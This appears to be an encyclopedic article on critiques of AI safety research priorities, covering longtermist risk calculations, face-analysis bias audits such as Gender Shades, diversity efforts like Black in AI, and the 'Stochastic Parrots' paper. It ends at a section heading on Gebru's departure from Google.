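# Community-centred and diversity-focused critiques of AI safety research priorities

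## What the critics object to, and how longtermists rank risks

Community-centred and diversity-focused critiques of artificial intelligence (AI) safety are about who decides which dangers researchers study. The critics hold that people affected by AI systems should help set the research agenda, and that a more diverse group of researchers should carry it out. In their view, AI safety has followed the concerns of a small, well-funded group worried about human extinction. Some critics add that this worry draws attention away from harms AI systems already cause, and some trace the ideas behind it to eugenics.

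The group they have in mind overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and expected-value reasoning to decide where money and careers do the most good. The movement was an early funder of AI safety, and many of its members are longtermists, who believe that improving the far future is a key moral priority because so many people may live then. Longtermists give special weight to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. This ranking reaches people outside philosophy departments as practical advice. The career-advice group 80,000 Hours, for example, tells readers in *The case for reducing existential risks* that this work could be the most important thing they do with their lives. Effective altruism is not the same as longtermism, however. Effective altruists also pay for bed nets against malaria, and some think this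 is a better use of the money.

### Three separate demands

Critics often press three demands together, and their opponents often answer them together.

The community-centred demand is that affected communities, meaning the people who bear the effects of an AI system whether or not they use or build it, help decide what researchers study, what engineers build and what counts as harm. The diversity-focused critique holds that a narrow group of researchers produces a narrow agenda, so universities, laboratories and funders must bring in other people. A demand for more weight on present harms, meaning harms that deployed systems already cause to identifiable people, concerns the agenda itself and leaves open who should set it.

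A person can accept any one of these criticisms without accepting the others. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) call the study of existential risk elitist and propose two separate remedies, diversifying the field and putting its policy proposals to democratic judgement. But they work on existential risk themselves, call the academic attention to extinction overdue, and do not ask for a turn to present harms. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) take nearly the opposite position. They want research on bias, privacy and misinformation to compete on equal terms with research on catastrophe, but they would consult people according to their expertise in reducing harm and give affected communities no special say. Diversity alone might not change a laboratory's research, since it could recruit on every continent and keep all its existing projects. A citizens' panel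 with real authority might rank engineered pandemics above biased hiring software, and those who had asked for the panel would have to accept that ranking.

Each demand also needs its own kind of evidence. Those who want a more diverse field in order to improve its research agenda have to show that researchers from different backgrounds choose different problems. The case for prioritising present harms depends on how large those harms are compared with others. The case for community authority can rest on community members knowing things that researchers do not. It can also rest on a right to decide, in which case it does not depend on the decisions turning out better.

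### AI safety in the broad and the narrow sense

"AI safety" has two meanings in this dispute. Under the broad meaning, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini call the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This includes both a study of discriminatory lending software and a study of whether a future system might resist being switched off. Under the narrow meaning, which they call the Catastrophic Conception, the field exclusively or mainly concerns catastrophic harms from future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think that many AI safety researchers would probably accept the broad definition if asked, but that the field often works by the narrow one. Their evidence, a set of self-descriptions from the field, shows that the narrow usage is common among prominent researchers and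 organisations, but not how common it is overall.

Writers also use very different thresholds for "catastrophic". *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sets the threshold at harm such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global political order, and treats existential risk as a subset of catastrophic risk. Other writers set it at one million deaths, or at five billion.

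AI ethics is research on harms that AI causes to people and groups, such as discrimination, surveillance, exploited labour and unaccountable decisions. Much of it is AI safety in the broad sense, but some of its questions have little to do with reducing harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini mention power, legitimacy and justice for people whom a system has already wronged. For example, a person whose loan application was rejected by a model may have a right to an explanation even if it prevents no future refusal. These questions matter a good deal to community-centred critics because their complaint is about legitimacy. A safety field could include every topic in AI ethics and still leave the same people choosing among them.

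Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the broad definition partly on grounds of coherence. Most technical safety work uses existing models, and methods for inspecting or supervising a model do not depend on how large the feared harm is. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training text. They also expect that a field which ranks projects by the harm they prevent will prevent more harm than one which puts future catastrophe first by definition. This is nearly true by construction, since it assumes that researchers can tell which projects prevent the most harm. It also leaves the ranking unsettled, because a longtermist can accept the broad definition and still argue that most of the harm lies in extinction. Harding and Kirk-Giannini allow for that, though they suspect the comparison will go against catastrophe-focused work.

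### The longtermist calculation

Longtermists usually compare actions by expected value, which they calculate by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. The argument for putting extinction first also assumes that a life counts the same whether the person lives now or in a million years, and that it is better, other things equal, if more good lives are lived. It further assumes that the future may hold vastly more people than the present, and that extinction would prevent all of those lives, with no later generation to repair the loss. On these premises, even a very small cut in the probability of extinction is worth a great many lives.

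The standard numbers come from *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an Earth that supports one billion people for another billion years. That makes 10^18 years of human life, or 10^16 (ten million billion) lives of a hundred years each. He presented the scenario as conservative because nobody in it settles other planets or lives as software.

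Suppose a research programme lowers the probability of human extinction by one in a million, say from 10 per cent to 9.9999 per cent. If only the 8.2 billion people now living count, the programme saves 8,200 lives in expectation. If 10^16 future people count, it saves 10 billion.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that $5,000 spent on bed nets can save a life from malaria. At that rate, saving 8,200 lives costs $41 million, so a donor who counts only the living should choose bed nets if the research programme costs more than that. For a donor who counts Bostrom's future people, the break-even point is $50 trillion.

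Thorstad, also a philosopher, grants the moral premises for the sake of argument but disputes the arithmetic. Humanity faces a risk of extinction in every century, and the figure of 10 billion is correct only if the programme lowers the cumulative risk over all ten million centuries. For humanity to have even one chance in a hundred million of lasting that long, the risk per century would have to fall below two in a million. Many longtermists put the risk for this century at fifteen to twenty per cent.

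His correction drastically lowers the figures in the worked example. In one version, the programme lowers the risk in this century only, and every later century carries a 20 per cent chance of extinction. If humanity survives this century, it can expect to last about five centuries, counting this one. With Bostrom's one billion lives per century, five billion lives are at stake instead of 10^16, and cutting the risk by one in a million saves 5,000 of them. If the later risk is 1 per cent per century, the same cut saves 100,000. Longtermists reply with the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that risk is high now but will soon drop to a permanently low level, so a generation that survives the dangerous period secures most of the long future. If they are right, the estimates become very large again, but the case then depends on a forecast about the safety of distant centuries as well as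 on the moral claim that future people count.

### The same priority without the far future

Someone who cares only about people now alive can also rank AI catastrophe first, if the risk is high and work on it can lower it substantially. Cutting the risk by one percentage point would save, in expectation, 82 million of the 8.2 billion people now alive, assuming the catastrophe would otherwise come within their lifetimes.

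| Cut in extinction risk | People who count | Expected lives saved | Cost of saving as many with bed nets, at $5,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 8.2 billion now living | 8,200 | $41 million |
| One in a million | 10^16 future people | 10 billion | $50 trillion |
| One percentage point | 8.2 billion now living | 82 million | $410 billion |

The last column is only a yardstick, since malaria does not threaten anything like 82 million people who could be saved at that price.

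In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley make this argument using the cost-benefit methods of American government agencies. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They assume that a ten-year package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, costing less than $400 billion, would lower the risk of such a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points over the decade. With a world population below nine billion, each American's risk of death would fall by at least five ninths of that, or about 0.055 points, which across 330 million Americans saves at least 181,500 lives in expectation. Agencies value small reductions in the risk of death by what people will pay for them. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounted at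 7 per cent a year for ten years, it is $646 billion, which still exceeds the cost.

The weakest part of the argument is the estimate that the package would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it with a thought experiment. They imagine many worlds that look like ours on the available evidence, and argue that the package would prevent a global catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call that a low bar, and it may be, but it is a judgement, not a measurement. They allot up to $10 billion to AI safety and governance but most of the money to pandemic defence, and they do not estimate separately what the AI spending would achieve. At their own valuation, $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of catastrophe over the decade by roughly one in 65,000.

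Shulman and Thornley favour this route partly for political reasons. They say the longtermist argument "overshoots" because a government that took it as a premise would have to impose extreme costs on people now alive for minuscule reductions in existential risk, which voters would not accept. They advise longtermists to argue in politics from ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead. Critics who object only to longtermism therefore leave much of the case for catastrophe-focused work unanswered. To answer Shulman and Thornley, they have to dispute the size of the risk or the effect of the proposed measures.

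### Where critics reject the calculation

Both routes need probabilities, and those for AI are uncertain. Shulman and Thornley use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10 per cent existential risk from AI over the next century. Ord multiplied a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by a 20 per cent chance of existential catastrophe if it arrives. Shulman and Thornley also report a survey of machine learning researchers whose median answer was 5 per cent. They acknowledge that in an earlier survey, such researchers gave implausibly different answers when the question changed only slightly. These figures date from 2020 and 2022, before the systems now in use, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check them against.

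Ord himself, writing with Hillerbrand and Sandberg, pointed out in *Probing the Improbable* (2008) that an expert's estimate of the probability of a disaster holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If a calculation gives a risk of one in a billion, but one in a thousand such calculations contains a serious mistake, the possible mistake matters far more than the calculated figure. The paper dealt with reassurances, such as those about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, but a critic can apply the same reasoning to a promised benefit. If a programme claims to lower extinction risk by one in a million, the chance that its reasoning is wrong is much larger than the claimed effect, and the programme might make things worse. Cremer and Kemp emphasise this last possibility, which they call response risk. None of this shows that the danger is small, because an argument that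 AI poses almost no risk may also be mistaken.

Critics also object that a sum of expected lives leaves out who bears the harm. Shulman and Thornley assume that a global catastrophe would put every person at the same risk of death. Their sum counts only American lives, each at the same value, and they mention lives saved in other countries as a further reason to pay for the measures. Someone who thinks that the worst off have a prior claim, or that a society must first repair injuries it has already done, will want to know more than the total. A defender can answer that extinction would kill the poorest communities along with everyone else. That is a good answer about extinction, but it does not cover lesser catastrophes or the costs of prevention, which may fall very unevenly. Thorstad observes that objections from fairness or prior duty carry little weight if existential risk work is claimed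 to be many orders of magnitude better than its rivals, since almost any consideration looks small beside such numbers. The same objections can be decisive when the estimates are lower.

The complaint closest to the community-centred demand is that few people take part in the calculation. This complaint is older than the argument about AI. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, a physicist's paper from 2000, objected that scientists picked by the managers of experimental facilities were deciding what risk of catastrophe was acceptable, using personal criteria that might not match general opinion. Cremer and Kemp make a similar case against existential risk research, which they say is done mostly in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area. They say its moral assumptions are rare even among philosophers, fewer than a quarter of whom identified in one survey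 with consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their outcomes. They also cite a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association in which 90 per cent of 760 respondents were men, but this evidence is weaker because it is of little use for describing the people who work on AI safety now.

Cremer and Kemp concede that an unrepresentative view may still be correct, but they argue that it is risky to let one small group's values decide under deep moral uncertainty. A defender might reply that research fields specialise, and that a small group studying extinction corrects an imbalance because most of the world's institutions ignore the subject. This reply has some force for scholarship, but less when the scholars advise governments, as Cremer and Kemp show that several do. Cost-benefit analysis gives the public some influence, because its valuations start from what ordinary people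 will pay for safety, but those people do not help decide which dangers are analysed.

### Why two camps are too few

Participants on both sides often describe the dispute as between a "near-term" camp and a "long-term" camp. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argue in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* that this picture merges four questions: whether a researcher studies current AI systems or much more advanced ones, whether the effects are immediate or distant, how certain those effects are, and whether the researcher looks at harms of every size or chiefly at extreme ones. Each question has a range of answers, and the answer to one does not determine the answers to the others.

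Prunkl and Whittlestone's clearest example of work that fits neither camp, as people usually describe them, is research on the long-term effects of present systems. Software in use today may entrench inequality in ways that later generations cannot undo, or permanently change what people expect of privacy. Prunkl and Whittlestone think researchers have neglected these effects because they fall outside both camps. They also show how the labels lead people to argue at cross purposes. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni used survey data to argue that superhuman AI was not coming soon and so was no threat to humanity. Two defenders of Bostrom replied that Bostrom's argument never assumed it was coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that the two sides disagreed about whether work on the problem was important and feasible now.

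Such disagreements rest on moral beliefs, such as those about duties to the living or to the worst off, and on factual beliefs about how fast AI will advance and whether anyone can usefully prepare. A person who gives priority to the worst off may study AI and social justice regardless of what she thinks about extinction. The scheme helps sort topics and motives, but it doesn't address who should choose among the topics, so it doesn't answer the demand for community authority.

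More recent evidence also fits poorly with a division into two camps. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk on one scale, over three rounds in which the experts could read and respond to each other's reasons anonymously. The experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if governments and organisations carried on as usual. Five stayed above 10 per cent even when the experts assumed practical countermeasures: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. These five include standard concerns of both catastrophe-focused researchers and their critics.

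Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies. The threshold for "catastrophic" was also uneven, since either more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion qualified. At the US Department of Transportation's main valuation of $11.8 million per life, a million deaths would amount to more than 100 times that sum. The experts named AI users and the general public as the most vulnerable, and developers of general-purpose AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies as the most responsible for acting. Saeri and colleagues chose the panel for its expertise and did not separately poll the groups it judged most vulnerable.

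## Gender Shades, Black in AI and the question of who does the research

Supporters of the diversity-focused critique often cite computer scientist Joy Buolamwini's audit of face-analysis software as evidence that researchers from different backgrounds choose different problems. Buolamwini, who is Black, was a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when she found that the face-tracking software she was using for a project could not detect her face until she put on a white mask. She wrote her 2017 master's thesis on how such software handles different faces, and extended the work with Timnit Gebru, who was then at Microsoft Research.

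### How the audit worked

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial gender classification products, which label a person in a photograph as male or female. Gender classification differs from face recognition, which matches a face to a known person.

In one standard set of test photographs, which the US government released in 2015, 79.6 per cent of the people had lighter skin and only 4.4 per cent were darker-skinned women. A product that misclassified all of those women and nobody else would still have scored 95.6 per cent. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a new set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because women held many of the seats and because skin colours in the African and Nordic countries lie near opposite ends of the human range.

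A dermatologist rated each face on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge skin cancer risk. Types I to III counted as lighter and types IV to VI as darker. Buolamwini and Gebru preferred skin type to race because racial categories differ between countries and each covers a wide range of skin tones. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3 per cent of the new dataset.

Gender Shades tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on the portraits in April and May 2017. The table gives the percentage of each group that each product misclassified. It also gives results for darker-skinned women from a second audit in August 2018.

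| Product | Darker women, 2017 | Darker men, 2017 | Lighter women, 2017 | Lighter men, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 4.1 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 17.0 |
| Amazon | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | 22.5 |

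Overall accuracy in 2017 ranged from 87.9 to 93.7 per cent, which hid most of the gap between groups. Because the Rwandan and Senegalese portraits varied more in pose and lighting, Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether photo quality explained the gap by analysing the 437 South Africans separately. The South African portraits were consistent, and the subjects' skin types varied widely. The gap remained, and every mistake Microsoft's product made in this group was on a darker-skinned woman. Buolamwini and Gebru did not claim that skin colour alone caused the errors. Darker skin may go along with face shapes or styles of appearance that were rare in the training data, which the companies had not disclosed.

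Other researchers had already found parts of this. A 2012 study reported that the kind of face recognition American police used was less accurate on women, Black people and young adults. In 2015 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that gender classifiers did worse on women. But NIST used country of origin as a stand-in for ethnicity, and none of its ten locations was in Africa or the Caribbean. Another team sorted all faces into "Caucasian" and "non-Caucasian" and concluded that ethnicity made no difference. So researchers knew that accuracy varied between groups, but their tests could easily miss the people for whom it was worst. Buolamwini's experience gave her a reason to study those people. This is good evidence that a researcher's background can matter, though one case cannot show how often it does.

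### What the named companies did

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their paper to the three companies in December 2017 and published it with the companies' names in February 2018. IBM released a new version of its product 66 days after receiving the paper, and Microsoft and Face++ followed after about six months.

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 to find out whether publicly naming the companies had led them to reduce their errors. Inioluwa Deborah Raji was then an engineering student at the University of Toronto. All three named companies had cut their error rates on darker-skinned women by at least 17 percentage points. The gap in error rates between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 20.8 to 1.5 points for Microsoft and from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM. The new audit also covered Amazon and Kairos, which the first had not, and their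 products performed much as the three companies' products had a year earlier. Amazon's misclassified nearly a third of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men.

The comparison suggests that naming companies puts useful pressure on them, but it involves only five companies, which were not randomly assigned. Amazon and Kairos have no 2017 results, so they may have been improving too. The named companies may also have tuned their products to this kind of portrait. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini found 17 per cent. IBM counted only the answers its product gave with at least 99 per cent confidence.

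Both audits came from outside the companies, but the companies chose the remedy, which was mostly more varied training data. IBM assembled Diversity in Faces, a face-recognition dataset, from photographs on the website Flickr, whose users had never agreed to be included. Communities that object to police surveillance may not want police software to recognise their members more reliably. The campaign went beyond improving accuracy after the racial-justice protests of June 2020, when IBM left the face-recognition market and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to police. The Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, has since studied "bug bounties" for algorithmic harms, adapting a computer-security practice in which companies reward outsiders who report flaws.

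### Error gaps and wrongful arrests since then

These figures are now out of date, since IBM has withdrawn its product and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would stop offering gender classification. The present concern is face recognition, where an error can lead the police to the wrong person. NIST tested 189 algorithms in 2019 and found that many produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

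Gaps of this kind persisted in software that police were using in 2025. That December, the British Home Office released the National Physical Laboratory's tests of the software police used to search their national database. At one setting, searches produced a false match for 0.04 per cent of white people, 4.0 per cent of Asian people and 5.5 per cent of Black people. The rate was 9.9 per cent for Black women and 0.4 per cent for Black men, so reporting results by race alone would again have hidden the worst one. The Home Office said it had bought replacement software without significant bias and planned to test it in early 2026.

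In January 2025 the *Washington Post* counted eight Americans whom police had wrongfully arrested after a face-recognition match, most of them Black. The police had skipped basic steps such as checking alibis. The count is a minimum, because police seldom disclose that they used the software, and it is too small to support a rate. More accurate software would not by itself stop officers from treating a match as proof. These harms are tiny on a longtermist's scale, but anyone can check them, unlike estimates of extinction risk.

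### Black in AI

Gebru also tried to change who attends AI research conferences. She told *MIT Technology Review* in 2018 that she had counted six Black people among about 8,500 attendees at the 2016 machine learning conference now called NeurIPS. In 2017 she and the computer scientist Rediet Abebe founded Black in AI, which held its first workshop at the conference that December. Black researchers presented their work at the workshop and met possible collaborators and employers.

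Visa decisions can keep researchers from attending a conference even when its call for papers is open to everyone. When NeurIPS met in Canada in 2018 and 2019, the Canadian government refused visas to many African researchers who had planned to attend the Black in AI workshop. In 2019 it turned down 24 academics from Africa and South America, and more than 70 applications were still pending less than a month before the conference.

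Black in AI has since grown into a year-round organisation. It pairs people applying to graduate school with mentors, helps pay application fees and has pressed universities to drop an expensive entrance examination. During the 2021 admissions season it helped more than 200 potential applicants. Some of its funding has come from large foundations, including $300,000 from the MacArthur Foundation in 2020. In 2021 it refused funding from Google in protest at the company's treatment of Gebru and two other employees. Gebru's disputed dismissal had taken place in December 2020.

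Most of this work helps people enter the field, and Black in AI does not tell its members what to study. Some have brought topics that might otherwise have been absent from the conference. Ramon Vilarino of the University of São Paulo, who came to NeurIPS in 2019 with the organisation's help, presented a study of racial and geographical bias in Brazilian credit scoring. But the number of people helped does not measure how much the research agenda has changed.

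### Why a researcher's background might matter

Philosophers of science have offered two main accounts of why the make-up of a field should affect what it finds. One is standpoint theory, which Sandra Harding (a different Harding from the co-author of *What Is AI Safety?*) defended in *Whose Science? Whose Knowledge?* (1991). It holds that what people readily notice depends on their social position. People disadvantaged by an arrangement often have to understand how it works to get by, while those who benefit from it don't need to. Harding concluded that researchers should start their questions from the lives of marginalised people. She thought this would make science more objective by exposing assumptions that insiders take for granted.

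Standpoint theory allows that oppressed people can be wrong and can disagree with each other. For Harding, a group achieves a standpoint by reflecting on its experience and struggling to change its situation. Someone may suffer from a biased system without knowing that it exists, and a researcher from another group can learn to start from the lives of the people it harms.

In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), Helen Longino argues that data support a hypothesis only with the help of background assumptions. NIST's figures from ten locations, for example, support conclusions about ethnicity in general only if those locations adequately represent the rest of the world. When everybody in a field shares an assumption, nobody is likely to question it. For Longino, objectivity therefore comes from criticism between people whose assumptions differ. Her account does not assume that any group sees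 better than another. She holds that a scientific community needs public places for criticism and shared standards for judging it. Its members must change their views in response to criticism, and nobody's view should prevail merely because its holder is powerful.

The two accounts support different reforms. Harding gives affected communities a special claim to be heard, which fits the community-centred critique. Longino recommends that researchers hold a wide range of assumptions, so a fairness laboratory might gain from hiring someone who worries about extinction. She also requires a laboratory to take its critics seriously once it has hired them.

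### Evidence from grants and publications

The best-known large studies of identity and topic choice cover sciences other than AI. In *Topic choice contributes to the lower rate of NIH awards* (2019), Hoppe, Litovitz and colleagues examined 157,549 applications for the main research grant of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research funder. Between 2011 and 2015 the NIH funded 10.7 per cent of applications from Black scientists and 17.7 per cent of those from white scientists.

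To see whether topic choice contributed to the funding gap between Black and white scientists, Hoppe and colleagues used software to sort NIH applications into 150 topics by similarity of wording. Eight topics contained 37.5 per cent of Black scientists' applications, and typical words in them included "socioeconomic", "disparity" and "adolescent". Another eight topics, with words such as "cartilage" and "neuron", had no Black applicants. Half of Black scientists' applications proposed research on human subjects, compared with about a third of white scientists'. Six of the eight topics Black scientists favoured had award rates below the NIH average. After controlling for other factors, including applicants' past achievements, the researchers estimated that topic choice accounted for over 20 per cent of the funding gap. Most of the gap therefore had other sources, and white applicants also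 did better than Black applicants within the favoured topics.

Lauer, Doyle and colleagues (2021), in *Associations of topic-specific peer review outcomes and institute and center award rates*, tested whether reviewers looked down on these topics, using 96,697 first-time applications from the same data. Lauer had also worked on the earlier study. In the 15 topics that drew half of all Black scientists' applications, reviewers chose 47.2 per cent of applications for full discussion, against 45.8 per cent in other topics, and gave similar scores. Yet the NIH funded 8.2 per cent of the applications in these 15 topics and 8.8 per cent of the others.

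Lauer and colleagues traced the difference mainly to the NIH's separate institutes, which have their own budgets and priorities. The National Eye Institute received fewer than 1 per cent of its applications from Black scientists and funded 15.5 per cent of all its applications. The institute for minority health received nearly 15 per cent of its applications from Black scientists and funded 6.2 per cent of all its applications. If it received more good applications on the same budget, its award rate would fall further. More Black scientists might change what people propose to study, but the division of money between institutes would still limit which research gets done.

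In *Intersectional inequalities in science*, Kozlowski, Larivière and colleagues (2022) analysed data on 5.4 million articles from 2008 to 2019 and 1.6 million first authors based in the United States. They did not know the authors' race, so they estimated it from census data on surnames. If 70 per cent of people with a surname were Black and 30 per cent were white, an author with that surname counted as 0.7 of a Black author and 0.3 of a white one. They inferred most authors' gender from given names. The surname method cannot classify individuals, and it probably blurs differences between Black and white Americans because many of them share surnames.

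Kozlowski and colleagues then compared topics within the social sciences, humanities and health research. Black authors wrote disproportionately often about racial discrimination and health disparities, and Latino authors about immigration and political identity. Women were most strongly represented in research on topics such as gender-based violence, nursing and pregnancy. White authors were spread most evenly across topics. The researchers estimated that if authorship over the past 40 years had matched the 2010 US population, there would have been 29 per cent more articles on public health, 26 per cent more on gender-based violence and 18 per cent more on mental health.

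They call this estimate coarse. It assumes that the missing researchers would have chosen topics in the same proportions as scientists from their groups, who may be unusual members of those groups. They also did not compare topics within computer science. In that field, a researcher's life clearly affects whose faces go into a test set, but it may have less effect on, say, the choice between two methods for training a model.

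Diversity could also produce new ideas that the field then neglects. Hofstra and colleagues, in *The Diversity–Innovation Paradox in Science* (2020), studied about 1.2 million American doctoral theses from 1977 to 2015. They counted a thesis as novel when it linked concepts that no earlier thesis had linked, and measured influence by how often later theses took up the link. Students from groups that were underrepresented in their discipline introduced more new links, but later theses took them up less often. Even when their ideas were equally influential, women and members of racial minorities were less likely to go on to research careers. The lower uptake does not by itself prove unfairness, because a new link may not be a good idea, but the difference in careers at equal influence is stronger evidence of it.

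### From different topics to a different agenda

All these studies report correlations, which might arise even if identity does not shape researchers' preferences. Black applicants to the NIH were more likely than white applicants to work at the institutions that received the least NIH money (33.9 per cent against 22.0 per cent), and these institutions may lack the equipment for some kinds of laboratory research. Supervisors may also steer students towards topics they think suitable for them. Kozlowski and colleagues describe the wide spread of white authors across topics as a "privilege of choice" and ask for causal studies. If part of the pattern reflects restricted choice, a fairer system might weaken the link between identity and topic. Equal opportunity would still justify recruiting from excluded groups, but recruitment would then change the research agenda less than the present figures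 suggest.

Identity also does not determine a researcher's opinions. More than 60 per cent of Black scientists' NIH applications fell outside the eight favoured topics. Black researchers also work on catastrophic risk, and an organisation called Black in AI Safety and Ethics exists to bring more of them into the safety field. Many diversity advocates would find it insulting for a funder to hire a Black researcher on the assumption that she will study racial bias. The statistical claim requires only a difference in averages, which the studies support for several fields, but they do not justify treating a single researcher as the spokesperson of a community.

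The objection about power seems to me the most serious for anyone who hopes to change research priorities through recruitment. Employees work on what their managers approve, and academics work on what someone will fund. Gebru was co-leading a team on AI ethics at Google when she lost her job. Buolamwini, by contrast, chose her own question as a student, and the companies responded to publicity and to each other. Diversity may have led to the audit's question, but she was able to pursue it and publish the answer because she was independent.

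Fairness research is also narrow in whom it studies. *WEIRD FAccTs* (Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues, 2023) examined 416 papers from 2018 to 2022 at the main conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in AI, where Buolamwini and Gebru had presented their audit at the first meeting in 2018. "WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, psychologists' label for the unrepresentative people they tend to study. Of the 416 papers, 128 used data about people whose country the researchers could establish. Of these, 84 per cent used data only about people from Western countries, and 63 per cent only about people from the United States. The comparable Western share at a leading conference on human-computer interaction was 73 per cent.

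Much of this comes from convenience, as fairness researchers often reuse a few public datasets, such as American census records and criminal-justice files. Septiandri and colleagues counted a dataset again each time a paper used it, so a German credit file on 1,000 people, which 13 papers used, counted as 13,000 participants. On that count, 93.6 per cent of all participants were American. Most of the variety came from researchers who interviewed or surveyed local people. Where authors worked did not explain why this conference was more Western than the other one, which suggests that recruiting authors abroad may change little if they download the same files. The figures show that a field devoted to unequal treatment can overlook most of the world, but they do not show who chose the research questions.

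## The DAIR Institute and research led by affected communities

Gebru's employment at Google ended in December 2020 because of a dispute over a paper about large language models, the kind of system behind today's chatbots. A year later she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which tries to put the demand for community-centred research into practice. In one of its main projects, the institute and its partners paid data labellers and content moderators to investigate their own workplaces.

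### The argument of "Stochastic Parrots"

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked what harm comes from making language models ever larger, and who suffers it. A language model learns to predict text from its context. Google's BERT had 340 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in 2019, and its Switch-C had 1.57 trillion in 2021. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and her co-authors reviewed other researchers' findings and ran no experiments of their own. They argued that the field should weigh the harms before building larger models.

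Bender and colleagues discussed environmental harm first. An earlier study had estimated that one training procedure, in which software also searched for the best network design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. An average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. Bender and colleagues asked whether people in the Maldives, or in flooded parts of Sudan, should bear this harm for English models when nobody was building comparable ones for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic. Later in 2021, a Google team that included Jeff Dean, the company's head of AI research, calculated that the 284-tonne figure was 88 times too high for a company with Google's equipment. The question of who bears the harm remains, but the emissions in that example are much smaller.

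Large models are also expensive. The same earlier study estimated that a 0.1-point gain on a standard translation score cost $150,000 in computing. Bender and colleagues feared that such costs would shut out poorer laboratories and the languages they might have worked on.

The longest part of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" shows how each step in collecting training data from the internet narrows the range of people it represents. OpenAI gathered the training text for GPT-2 from pages that Reddit users had linked to. In a 2016 survey, 67 per cent of American Reddit users were men and 64 per cent were aged 18 to 29. Developers then filtered what they had collected, and one large dataset left out every page that contained any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them to do with sex. This removed pornography, but it must also have removed pages that gay and transgender people had written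 about themselves.

A model trained on old text may also preserve attitudes that a society has since given up, a problem Bender and colleagues called "value-lock". As a remedy, they proposed choosing data deliberately and collecting only as much as a project could document. Without documentation, nobody could find out what the data contained, and people harmed by it would have no recourse.

The title refers to their claim about meaning. They argued that a language model joins up sequences of words according to how such sequences combine in its training text, "without any reference to meaning". "Stochastic" means governed by chance. Readers supply the meaning themselves, because people are used to assuming that someone stands behind a fluent sentence. Several harms follow from this:

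- A model repeats stereotypes and abuse from its training text, and its output may end up in the training text of later models.
- When a model sorts or ranks people, its biases affect decisions, and neither the user nor the person concerned can see them.
- Extremists can produce endless messages that make a recruit feel surrounded by like-minded people.
- Readers trust a fluent translation even when it is wrong. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after software turned his "good morning" into "attack them".
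- Users can extract personal information that a model has memorised, and larger models were more prone to this.

The 2017 arrest involved Facebook's translation software, so it is evidence about misplaced trust in machine translation, and only by analogy about large language models. Most of the list does not depend on the claim about meaning, the part other researchers have disputed most. A biased ranking, for example, does the same damage whether or not the system understands the words. Bender and colleagues also suspected that work on larger models was leading language research to a dead end. This looks less likely now that larger models have become useful for so many tasks.

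They also acknowledged that their advice against ever-larger models might hurt deaf people, a group they wanted to protect. Larger models had improved speech recognition, which can provide captions. But they argued that the largest models were too slow for live captioning and that other methods might work as well. If large models proved necessary, developers could look for ways to limit their misuse, such as marking synthetic text so that others could detect it.

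Bender and colleagues ended by asking for research "that centers the people who stand to be adversely affected". They wanted researchers to identify these people before building a system, learn what they valued and design it with them. This is a mild form of the community-centred demand, because the researchers would still decide whom to consult and what to do with the answers.

### How Gebru left Google

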